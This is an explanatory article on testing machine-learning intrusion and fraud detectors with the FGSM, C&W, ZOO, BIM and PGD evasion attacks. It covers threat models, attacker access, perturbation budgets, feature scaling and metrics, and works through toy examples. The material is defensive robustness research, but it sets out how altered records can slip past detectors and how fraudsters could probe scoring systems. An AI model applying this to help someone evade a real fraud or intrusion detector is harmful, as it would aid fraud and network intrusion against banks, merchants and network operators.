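# Why intrusion and fraud detectors are tested with the FGSM, C&W and ZOO attacks

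## What do intrusion and fraud classifiers do, and what is an attack on one?

A network intrusion detection system watches traffic for signs of hostile activity, and a fraud detection system does the same for payments. Many systems of both kinds now use a machine-learning classifier, a program that learns from labelled past records to sort new ones into classes such as "attack" and "normal", or "fraudulent" and "genuine". Older intrusion detectors compare traffic with a list of known attack patterns, which raises few false alarms but misses new attacks (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024, *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*). Classifiers can generalise further, but a small change to a hostile record is sometimes enough to make them classify it as harmless.

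Researchers and engineers measure this weakness by attacking the classifier. They often use three methods first built for image classifiers. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM, 2014) changes every feature of a record in one step. The Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W, 2016) searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO, 2017) runs a similar search using only the scores the classifier returns.

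### What the model reads

An intrusion classifier usually reads flow records. A flow is a sequence of packets sent between the same two addresses and ports using the same protocol, and a flow record is a table row that summarises it. Most routers and switches can export these records in NetFlow, a format Cisco developed in 1996. The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) rates NetFlow data as more practical than custom features because many networks already collect it.

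Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2020), in *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, converted four public datasets into rows of 12 fields. Before training they dropped the two addresses and two port numbers, since a model could otherwise learn which machines played the attacker in the experiment. Eight fields remained. Here is an invented row of that kind, for a probe that knocks on a closed port and gets a refusal:

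| Protocol | TCP flags | Application | Bytes in | Bytes out | Packets in | Packets out | Duration (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (TCP) | 22 | 0 (unknown) | 44 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A raw card transaction holds even less: a time, a customer number, a terminal number and an amount. The identifiers are no use to most models as they stand, because terminal 3548 is not "larger" than terminal 1983 in any sense that matters. Engineers therefore compute extra columns from the customer's and the terminal's history. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation*, a chapter of an online textbook, does this for simulated payments. One of its fraudulent rows, with some columns left out, reads:

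| Amount | Weekend | Night | Customer's purchases, last day | Average amount, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59.15 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 29.14 |

An amount of 59.15 is unremarkable by itself, so any suspicion about the row comes from the computed columns. The average includes this payment, and the customer's other five purchases were only about 23 each on average.

### The models

Five families of classifier are common. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. A linear support vector machine also uses a weighted sum, but training places the boundary to leave the widest possible margin between the classes. A random forest combines many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. Gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost and LightGBM, also combine many trees, but training adds them one at a time, each correcting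 errors that the earlier ones left. A small neural network passes the features through a few layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear function between them.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one column with a threshold. This suits tables well because columns of bytes, milliseconds and yes-or-no flags don't need a common scale. A series of tests can also capture combinations, such as a high amount at night. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system*, a tree only two tests deep learned from examples to flag payments above 218.67, close to the simulation's rule that marked every payment above 220 as fraud.

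The table below shows that chapter's results alongside those of Alatawi (2026), who trained fifteen detectors on network flows in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hostile records caught and the share of normal records passed. Average precision, explained later, measures how well a model ranks frauds above genuine payments. All scores are for unaltered records.

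| Model | Balanced accuracy, network flows (Alatawi) | Average precision, card payments (Fraud Detection Handbook) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.81 | 0.606 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.83 | – |
| Single decision tree, unlimited depth | 0.98 | 0.309 |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.658 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | 0.639 |
| Small neural network | 0.95 | – |

The trees clearly do best on network flows. On card payments, the tree ensembles lead logistic regression by only a few points, and the single deep tree does worst, having memorised its training week perfectly. One week of simulated payments is weak evidence for a ranking, but the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection* also describes random forests and boosting as the state of the art.

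Testers have difficulty using FGSM and C&W on decision trees, a popular type of classifier, because both attacks require a score that changes smoothly. A tree's score stays flat as a feature changes, then jumps when the feature crosses a threshold.

### A toy detector

The example for all three attacks is a logistic regression with three features, which is small enough to work through by hand. The features are packet rate, flow duration and the share of connections that failed, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Their weights are w = (2, −1, 3), and the bias, a constant added to the weighted sum, is −2. A higher packet rate or a larger share of failed connections therefore makes traffic more suspicious, and a longer flow makes it less suspicious.

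Take a hostile record x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6). The weighted sum is

z = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 − 2 = 0.4.

This number is the log-odds of "attack": the natural logarithm of the probability of "attack" divided by the probability of "normal". Converting it back gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.599.

With the usual threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to log-odds of zero, the detector flags the record. It does so without much confidence.

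### Evasion, loss and gradient

Intrusion datasets use the word "attack" as the label for hostile traffic, whereas FGSM, C&W and ZOO are attacks on the classifier. They are evasion attacks, which change an input while the classifier is in use so that it mislabels that input. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Poisoning attacks instead corrupt the data from which the classifier learns.

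To find a useful change, an attacker needs some measure of how wrong the model is, and can use the loss from training. For a record whose true label is "attack", the standard loss of a logistic regression is −ln p. This loss is zero when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. For the toy record, it is −ln 0.599 ≈ 0.51.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that can vary. In training, the records stay fixed and the weights move in the direction that lowers the loss. An evasion attack turns this around: the weights stay fixed and the record moves in the direction that raises the loss. For the toy detector the gradient with respect to the record is

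(p − 1) × w ≈ −0.401 × (2, −1, 3) ≈ (−0.80, 0.40, −1.20).

A minus sign means that lowering the feature raises the loss. The attacker therefore wants a lower packet rate, a longer flow and fewer failed connections. The slope is steepest for failed connections. An attacker who cannot see inside the model has to get this information some other way.

### How large a change counts

An attacker who could rewrite a hostile record completely could get it past any detector. Testers therefore limit how much the record can change, and call this limit the perturbation budget, ε. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) give the usual definition, in which an attack succeeds if the altered record is within distance ε of the original and the classifier labels it wrongly.

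The distance between the original record and the changed one can be measured with the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature, or the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). If the attacker lowers the toy record's packet rate by 0.03 and its share of failed connections by 0.04, the change has an L∞ size of 0.04 and an L2 size of 0.05. The probability of "attack" falls from 0.599 to 0.555, so the detector still flags the record.

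A shift of 0.04 in all eight columns of a NetFlow record has an L∞ size of 0.04 but an L2 size of 0.11. Two studies that both report a budget of 0.1 may therefore have allowed very different changes if they used different norms.

Scaling also affects how large a change an attack budget allows. Most tests rescale every column so that its smallest value in the data becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. Dyrmishi and colleagues illustrate evasion with a payment that changes from 100 to 101 euros. If the amounts in a dataset run from 0 to 10,000 euros, that change has a size of 0.0001 after scaling, and an L∞ budget of 0.04 would allow a change of 400 euros. Even a small distance doesn't guarantee that a real payment or connection could produce the altered row.

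### Scoring a detector

Accuracy, the share of records that a model labels correctly, is a poor guide when one class is rare. The *creditcard* dataset (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, 2015) covers two days of European card transactions, with 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, or 0.17%. A detector that labels every payment genuine is 99.83% accurate but catches no fraud. A detector that catches 400 of the frauds and wrongly stops 1,000 genuine payments is more useful, but it makes 1,092 mistakes, so its accuracy is lower, at 99.62%.

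Recall and precision distinguish the two detectors. Recall is the share of frauds that a detector catches, which is zero for the first and 81% for the second. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, which for the second detector is 400 out of 1,400, or 29%. Whether 29% is acceptable depends on how much missed frauds and false alarms cost. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* notes that a missed fraud usually costs more than a false alarm, but that there is no agreement on how to measure the cost of fraud.

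Both figures also depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more frauds but also stops more honest customers. The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) covers every threshold, and average precision is a common way to compute it. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* works through an example with ten payments, two of them fraudulent. The model gives the frauds scores of 0.9 and 0.35, while two genuine payments score 0.45 and 0.40 and the rest score 0.2 or less. Ranked by score, the frauds come first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first payment and 0.5 at the fourth, where two of the four payments so far are frauds. Each fraud adds half of the recall, so the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A model that scores at random gets roughly the share of frauds in the data, which is 0.2 in this example and 0.0017 on the European transactions.

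Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the share of genuine payments wrongly stopped. In the Handbook's comparison, the deep decision tree has a higher ROC area than the two-question tree (0.788 to 0.763) but a lower average precision (0.309 to 0.496). Average precision is more relevant for fraud, because investigators can check only around one payment in a thousand, and most of the ROC curve covers alarm rates far higher than that.

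These metrics all describe the detector. The attack is measured by its success rate, the share of altered malicious records that the detector accepts as harmless. This rate needs a baseline because the detector also misses some unaltered malicious records. Alatawi's logistic regression caught 78% of malicious flows before anyone altered them, so an attack that changed nothing would have a 22% success rate. Careful testers alter only records that the detector originally caught, or report the detector's recall before and after the attack.

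### The datasets

Public payment data are scarce, and Allen (2025), in *CardSim*, argues that this scarcity holds back the pace, diversity and reproducibility of fraud research. Intrusion researchers have more to choose from, though much of it comes from staged attacks on test networks. In practice the same few sets keep returning:

- NSL-KDD (2009) is a cleaned-up version of a 1999 competition set. Its 41 features describe connections on a simulated military network.
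- CICIDS2017 holds five days of staged traffic from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, with around 80 features per flow.
- NF-UQ-NIDS (2020) is the merger of the four sets that Sarhan and colleagues converted to NetFlow. It has 11,994,893 flows, 23% of them hostile. A later version, which *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (2021) describes, has 75,987,976 flows, 67% of them hostile, so results on the two are not interchangeable.
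- IEEE-CIS (2019) contains about 590,000 labelled online payments from a public competition. About 3.5% are fraudulent.
- The European credit-card set is the one with 492 frauds. For confidentiality, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues replaced every field except time and amount with 28 mathematical mixtures of the originals, named V1 to V28.
- German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants as "good" or "bad" risks. It is a credit-scoring set and contains no fraud labels, although papers on attacks against financial models often use it alongside the others.

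## Which attacker does each test stand for?

An attack's success rate depends on what the attacker can see and do. A detector might stop nearly every altered record from someone who is guessing but almost none from someone who has a copy of the model. Testers therefore begin with a threat model, a description of the assumed attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The resources needed to attack a live network or payment system also rule out many attacks that are possible in theory.

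### Goal, knowledge, capability and cost

The attacker usually wants to get a hostile record past the detector, which is called evasion. An intruder wants a scan to pass as normal traffic, and a fraudster wants the bank to approve a payment on a stolen card. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a taxonomy (AI 100-2) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies evasion as an integrity violation because it makes the system give wrong answers. It separates evasion from attacks on availability, which stop people from using a system, and attacks on privacy, which extract information from it.

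Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the model, its training data, its input features and any defences around it. Capability covers what the attacker can change. Most tests express capability as a perturbation budget and let the attacker edit the table row directly. A real intruder has to change the traffic that produces the row, for example by adding delays to lengthen a flow.

An attack takes money and time, and it risks discovery. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) examines how much control an attacker could plausibly have over a detector. To query an intrusion detector, an intruder must send more suspicious traffic, and spacing the queries out to avoid notice may take days or weeks. A fraudster's queries can use up stolen cards, because the bank may cancel a card after a declined payment.

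### Levels of access

Tests differ most in how much they assume the attacker knows about the system. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge, black-box if the attacker has little or none, and gray-box for anything in between. They also divide black-box attacks by whether a query returns a confidence score or only a label.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the attack of that name, classifies attackers by whether they can run back propagation, the calculation that produces a neural network's gradients, and whether they can submit any input and observe the output. An "open-box" attacker can do both, a black-box attacker can do only the second, and a "no-box" attacker can do neither.

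This table matches the two sets of terms. The last column shows what each attacker learns from the toy detector about the hostile record (0.5, 0.4, 0.6).

| Access | Vassilev and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | White-box | Open-box | The weights (2, −1, 3), the bias and every gradient |
| Surrogate with transfer | Gray-box or black-box | Black-box or no-box | An estimate from a stand-in model |
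| Score | Black-box, score-based | Black-box | 0.599 |
| Decision | Black-box, decision-based | Black-box | "Attack" |
| No queries | Black-box | No-box | Nothing |

### White-box access

An attacker who has the model can work out on their own computer how to alter a record so that the detector misses it. They don't need the live system until the altered record is ready, so the operator won't notice the preparation. The attacker might be a former member of the security team who kept the model file, or a bank's data scientist who passes the model to a card-fraud ring.

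*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* rates white-box access as unlikely, because detectors run on machines that require high administrative privileges and accept connections from only a few other machines. An intruder who took over such a machine would have more direct options than adjusting flow records. White-box tests therefore best represent an attacker who has a copy of the model but no control over the one in use.

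### A surrogate and transfer

An attacker who doesn't have the model can build or buy a stand-in, called a surrogate, and alter records to fool that instead. Altered records that also fool the real detector are said to transfer.

Suppose an intruder trains a surrogate for the toy detector and gets weights of (1.6, −0.5, 3.4). These differ from the real weights but have the same signs, so the intruder correctly chooses to lower the packet rate, lengthen the flow and reduce the share of failed connections. Changing each feature by 0.08 in those directions takes the real detector's log-odds from 0.4 to −0.08, and the detector no longer flags the record. If the surrogate had the wrong sign for duration, the intruder would shorten the flow instead. The log-odds would fall only to 0.08, and the detector would still flag the record.

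The intruder at this level might be a customer of the same security vendor. They could install the product in a private laboratory and query it as often as they liked, even if its internal settings were hidden. They would first have to find out which product the target uses, buy it and imitate the target's network. An attack that worked in the laboratory could still fail if the target's configuration were unusual.

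The fraudster might run an online shop and train a surrogate classifier on the shop's past payments, including those that turned out to be fraudulent. The shop wouldn't know what its customers bought elsewhere, so the surrogate would lack some of the columns that a bank computes from customers' purchase histories.

Vassilev and colleagues describe some methods that train a surrogate by querying the target and others that train several models without querying it. They also report that researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection system by training a "shadow" model and using what they learned from it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, stress that success depends heavily on how similar the surrogate is to the target. Measured transfer rates between intrusion detectors vary widely.

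### Score access

An attacker who sees the score can tell whether a small change helped, even when the label stays the same. If the attacker lowers the toy record's packet rate by 0.01, the probability of "attack" falls from 0.599 to 0.594. The detector still flags the record, but the attacker now knows which way to move that feature.

In payments, businesses often receive risk scores that their customers never see. Stripe, a large payment processor, gives merchants on some plans a score from 0 to 99 for each payment, according to its documentation page *Transaction risk prevention*. By default, it blocks payments that score 75 or more. It also offers card issuers a real-time risk score to use when deciding whether to authorise a payment.

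The fraudster with score access could therefore be a dishonest merchant or someone using a hijacked business account. Hijacking is plausible, since Krebs on Security's *An Anti-Fraud Service for Fraudsters* (2013) described an underground fraud-checking service that appeared to rely on compromised accounts at legitimate information services. But the scores may not be exact, because Stripe alters the reported score for a small subset of payments to measure how well its models perform. This could mislead anyone interpreting tiny differences between scores.

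An intruder would normally need the detector's logs or console to see its confidence scores, and only administrators can open those. A more plausible attacker is a customer of a cloud service that returns a confidence score for each traffic record they submit.

### Decision access

Labels alone give much less information. The toy detector returns "attack" whenever the packet rate is reduced by less than 0.2, so most small changes produce the same label. Vassilev and colleagues describe methods for attackers who see only labels, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, which search along the border between two labels.

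The fraudster here makes small card payments to see which ones go through. Criminals already make such payments in bulk, but they do it to learn which stolen cards still work. At the peak of a wave of these attempts in 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million a day.

A person at the checkout may not even learn the label, because Stripe tells merchants to present a suspected-fraud decline as a generic one, which hides whether a fraud model stopped the payment. Probing can also change the next record. If a model counts a customer's purchases over the last day, ten test payments on one card raise that count by ten.

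An intruder can learn the detector's label for their traffic if the detector automatically blocks what it flags. They send data from a machine they control inside the network and check whether it arrives outside. This works only if the intruder knows that any block comes from the detector rather than another system, such as a firewall.

### No queries

Most intrusion detectors send their alerts only to administrators, so an intruder who has taken over one office computer may not learn whether they were detected until a person investigates and responds. Similarly, a fraudster with a single stolen card may get only one response from a fraud detector.

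These attackers can still craft records against a surrogate model and use them on the real detector, or they can rely on their knowledge of the field. Network detectors all read packets or summaries of them, so an expert can guess some of the features. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* ranks this kind of attack as the most realistic. The intruder changes real traffic and knows some of the features, but gets no feedback and has no access to the training data. Someone of average skill could attempt it with few resources.

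### Matching the tests to the attackers

FGSM stands for an attacker who has the model or a surrogate but spends little effort on each record, because the attack takes only one step. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM's designers aimed for speed rather than the smallest change.

The C&W attack searches repeatedly for the smallest change to an input that makes the model misclassify it, so it stands for a patient attacker with full access to the model. Carlini and Wagner, who designed the attack, call full access "a conservative and realistic assumption" because an outsider can train a surrogate model and then use the attacks that work on it against the real one.

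A human viewer can miss a small change to an image. Few people inspect individual flow records, but changes can still set the attacker back, since a slower scan takes longer and a smaller fraudulent payment earns less. Distance only roughly measures these losses. Lengthening a flow by 0.1 and lowering its packet rate by 0.1 count equally in both the L∞ and L2 norms, though one may not affect the intruder at all and the other may delay the whole operation. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that altered malware must keep its harmful behaviour, but the change need not always be small.

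ZOO stands for an outsider who can query the detector for its scores, such as the dishonest merchant. It does not stand for the person making small card payments, who sees only approvals and declines. None of the three attacks works directly from these decisions, so a tester needs a decision-based attack or a surrogate model to represent that person.

The same attack can also represent different people depending on how the tester runs it. FGSM represents an insider if the gradients come from the detector itself, but an outsider who never queries the detector if they come from a surrogate trained on public data. Engineers may run ZOO on their own tree ensembles because trees have no useful gradients, without any outsider in mind. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the tester states which model supplied the gradients or scores.

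### The case for assuming a strong attacker

White-box attackers are rare but still worth testing against. Security engineers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 1883 that a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, but accept that a defender can keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and queries cannot extract it.

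Keeping a detector's weights secret offers limited protection. An outsider can train an imitation by querying the detector, and if the weights leak, retraining on the same data would probably produce a similar model. The survey *The Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning in Network Security* (2019) also treats the success of black-box attacks as evidence that obscurity is a weak defence.

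Commercial products carry another risk because many organisations may share one model. A thief who stole a vendor's training data could prepare attacks against all of the vendor's customers. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a universal evasion attack, in which one kind of change works on many inputs, against the security company Cylance's malware detector. They describe it as a demonstration by researchers that did not lead to real-world attacks.

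A strong attacker also finds rare failures that random testing would miss, because it searches for them deliberately. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

### When a failed attack rules out weaker ones

By the worst-case argument, if an attacker with full knowledge fails, one who knows less should fail too. Carlini and colleagues state the rule that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse.

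The rule is sound if the white-box result covers every allowed change. Suppose an attacker may change each feature of the toy record by at most 0.05. The largest possible fall in the log-odds is

0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.3.

The log-odds start at 0.4 and can't fall below 0.1 within that budget, so the detector will flag every version of the record the attacker can make. Knowledge helps an attacker find a change that works, so it doesn't help here, because no such change exists.

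For most models, testers can't calculate the worst case so easily. They run an attack and see whether it fails, which may only mean that the attack missed a record that would have passed. Uesato and colleagues express this with two quantities:

L = the average, over all records, of the highest loss that any allowed change can cause

L̂ = the average loss that one particular attack causes

L̂ cannot exceed L. The difference, L − L̂, is called the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A low L̂ may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is poor.

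On a decision tree, a white-box FGSM attack can fail where an attacker with no knowledge of the model succeeds. The two-question tree from the Fraud Detection Handbook flags payments above 218.67. An FGSM attacker with complete access to that tree can't get a fraudulent payment of 221 past it, because the score is flat around 221, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the payment unchanged. A fraudster who knows nothing about the model but happens to charge 218 gets through.

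The same thing happens with neural networks. Uesato and colleagues tested several defences for image classifiers with gradient-free attacks, which need only the model's outputs. One defence, PixelDefend, kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation but less than 10% under theirs. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend running gradient-free attacks alongside gradient-based ones. The gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse. If they do better, the defence has probably obscured the model's gradients without making it robust.

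The two attackers must also face the same limits. No attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.05 can get the toy record past the detector. But an outsider who lowers the packet rate by 0.25 and changes nothing else brings the log-odds to −0.1 and gets past it. That outsider may know much less than the white-box attacker, but makes a larger change than the test allowed.

Limits on the size of changes can also allow the attacker too much. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails against small, norm-limited changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This argument is less convincing for traffic and payments than for images, because the altered row may describe a connection or purchase that could never happen.

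### Who can see the scores?

A more specific objection to ZOO is that few detectors return scores to outsiders. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) criticises black-box studies that assume unrestricted access to an intrusion detector's answers. It rates the real-world feasibility of query-based methods as low because the queries are resource-intensive, slow and easy to detect. This is a strong reason not to present a ZOO success rate as an ordinary intruder's chance of success.

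The people who run these tests can often see the model's scores. A vendor can query its own product in a laboratory without setting off alarms. An outside auditor may have access to a scoring service but not to the model behind it, which is the access ZOO assumes. For these testers, the test measures how easily the model can be fooled, whether or not a criminal could run the same search on the live system.

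Hiding the scores still helps because an attacker then needs more queries, but it does not make the model itself any harder to fool. Carlini and colleagues report that the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, often finds changes about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, though it needs many more queries. A bank that returns only "approved" or "declined" therefore also needs to limit how many times someone can try.

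## How does FGSM work, and what does it measure?

FGSM computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived it from the idea that neural networks behave almost like linear models over short distances.

### The best step on a straight slope

Call the loss J, the record x and the change to it η. Close to x, the loss is roughly

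J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ,

where g₁ to gₙ are the slopes that make up the gradient, ∇J. The attacker wants the right-hand side to be as large as possible. An L∞ budget lets each feature change by anything from −ε to ε, whatever the other features do, so the attacker can choose each change separately. The best choice is +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇J).

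The sign function turns each positive slope into 1 and each negative slope into −1, and leaves zero as zero. A feature with a slope of 0.01 therefore moves as far as one with a slope of 10. This makes sense under L∞, which measures only the largest change to any feature, so moving the weaker features by the same amount doesn't make the perturbation larger.

Carlini and Wagner write the formula with a minus sign because their version lowers the loss for a label the attacker wants instead of raising the loss for the true label. For a detector with only two labels, both versions give the same step.

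### FGSM on the toy detector

The toy detector's gradient at the hostile record (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) is about (−0.80, 0.40, −1.20), so the signs are (−1, 1, −1). With ε = 0.1, the record becomes

x' = (0.5 − 0.1, 0.4 + 0.1, 0.6 − 0.1) = (0.4, 0.5, 0.5).

Its log-odds are now

z = 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 − 2 = −0.2,

down from 0.4. The probability of "attack" falls from 0.599 to 0.450, and the record passes.

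The straight-line estimate put the loss at 0.75, up from 0.51, but the loss actually reaches 0.80 because it curves upwards. This error doesn't affect the choice of step, because the loss rises whenever the log-odds fall. By the earlier worst-case calculation, the log-odds can fall by at most 6ε. FGSM achieves this fall, so it is the best possible L∞ attack on this detector, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues call the method "exact" for logistic regression. The record passes if 6ε is greater than 0.4, so any ε above 0.4/6 ≈ 0.067 is enough.

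With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves each feature by the full 0.1, even when a smaller change would evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner explain that it "was designed to be *fast*, rather than optimal".

The direction of the changes matters a lot. If an attacker changed each feature by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the toy record would pass only about one time in 36, because most random changes partly cancel out.

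The effect also grows with the number of features. If a linear model has n features and the average size of its weights is m, an FGSM step shifts the weighted sum by ε × m × n. With the same average weight size, the sum would shift ten times as far in a detector with 80 features as in one with eight. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated this accumulation on a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when FGSM changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range.

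### When the slope changes

A neural network's slopes can change as the record moves, but FGSM uses only the slopes at the starting point. Suppose a detector reads only a flow's duration, d, and treats both very short and very long flows as suspicious:

z = 20 × (d − 0.5)² − 0.1.

A hostile flow with d = 0.4 has log-odds of 0.1, so the detector flags it. The gradient correctly shows that a slightly longer flow would look less suspicious. With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the flow to 0.5, where the log-odds are −0.1, and the detector passes it. With ε = 0.3, FGSM overshoots to 0.7, where the log-odds are 0.7 and the flow looks more suspicious than before. The larger budget also allows a move to 0.5, but FGSM always moves by the full ε.

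The remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this as the Basic Iterative Method (BIM):

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ))).

Here α is the size of each step, and "Clip" keeps every feature within ε of its original value. With α = 0.05, BIM gets the example flow past the detector on its first step, at d = 0.45.

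Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) works the same way, but usually starts from a random point within the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) also restarts it from many points, because different starts can lead to different peaks in the loss. The paper tests PGD on an image classifier trained to resist the attack. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares FGSM with a 40-step PGD on a six-layer neural network that sorts network flows into 12 classes. The table shows each model's accuracy.

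| Model and budget | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, ε = 8 brightness levels of 255 (Mądry) | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |
| Flow classifier, ε = 0.01 (Raj) | 99.1% | 95.5% | 85.4% |
| Flow classifier, ε = 0.1 (Raj) | 99.1% | 49.5% | 28.7% |

Testing with FGSM alone would have made both models look more robust than they are. At the smallest budget, PGD caused nearly four times as many additional errors on the flow classifier as FGSM did.

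The gap isn't always this large. Mądry and colleagues note that when the allowed perturbation is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to do nearly as well as PGD. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five attacks on 11 tabular datasets. FGSM, BIM and PGD had almost identical success rates on several of the purely numerical ones.

BIM can become less effective if its steps are too large. When He and colleagues used it on a transformer, a more complex neural network, its success rate on one dataset fell from 100% to about 40% as ε grew. Cutting the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the number of steps to 20 removed the drop. A tester who had kept the original settings might have overestimated the model's robustness.

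### What ε means on a table

Pixels in an image all use the same brightness scale, but a table may mix euros, packet counts and yes-or-no flags, so testers have to rescale the columns before one ε can apply to all of them. Min-max scaling is the usual way to rescale a column to run from 0 to 1. Z-score scaling instead subtracts the column's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. An ε of 0.1 therefore means a change of a tenth of the column's range under min-max scaling, but a tenth of a standard deviation under z-score scaling.

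This table shows what that means for three invented columns:

| Column | Range | Standard deviation | Change allowed, min-max | Change allowed, z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment amount | 0 to 10,000 euros | 250 euros | 1,000 euros | 25 euros |
| Packets in a flow | 0 to 5,000 | 15 | 500 | 1.5 |
| Night-time flag | 0 or 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

The min-max budget is 40 times as large for payments, 333 times as large for packets and 2.5 times as large for the flag, so no single conversion factor can make the two kinds of test comparable. Min-max budgets also depend heavily on extreme values. If the data included one payment of 50,000 euros, the same ε would allow every payment to change by up to 5,000 euros.

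The two scales are easy to confuse. Raj and colleagues used z-scores, so their ε of 0.01 is a hundredth of a standard deviation, but they describe it as 1% of the "normalized feature range". For the payments above, a hundredth of a standard deviation would be 2.50 euros, or 0.025% of the range.

*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) shows that, for a linear model, rescaling the inputs is equivalent to changing the attacker's budget. Suppose the toy detector measured packet rate from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. An equivalent detector would give that feature a weight of 0.2 instead of 2. With ε = 0.1, FGSM would then lower the log-odds by 0.42 instead of 0.6, and the hostile record would only just pass. The detector makes the same decisions, but it looks more robust.

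*Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) warns that using one tolerance for every column can be misleading, and proposes measuring changes in percentiles instead. With an ε of 0.05, a payment larger than 60% of the others could move anywhere between the 55th and 65th percentiles. *CaFA* (2025) favours a standardised L∞ distance because the same numerical change can take different amounts of effort in different columns. With either approach, testers still need to state what ε means in euros or packets.

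### Every column moves, including categories

FGSM changes every column whose slope isn't zero. In He and colleagues' tests on numerical tables, FGSM, BIM and PGD typically changed 80% to 100% of the columns. The altered rows were often statistical outliers, because the attacks did not preserve the way columns normally vary together. On Adult, a table of census records, nearly all the altered rows were outliers. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) attributes this to the norms, which limit the size of a change but do not preserve correlations or the boundaries between categories.

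Columns that hold categories cause a further problem. Engineers often replace a column such as "protocol" with one yes-or-no column for each option, which is called one-hot encoding. A TCP flow is then (1, 0, 0) in the columns for TCP, UDP and ICMP. An FGSM step of 0.1 could turn this into (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), which doesn't represent any protocol. Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, require each of these columns to be 0 or 1 and their sum to be 1. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) also criticises FGSM for adding 0.1 to binary features instead of switching them.

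Giving each category a single number doesn't solve this. TCP is protocol 6 and UDP is 17, but protocol 7 isn't a slight variation on TCP. Raj and colleagues' 30 inputs included a protocol number, a flow identifier and a timestamp. An attack on all 30 shifts these too.

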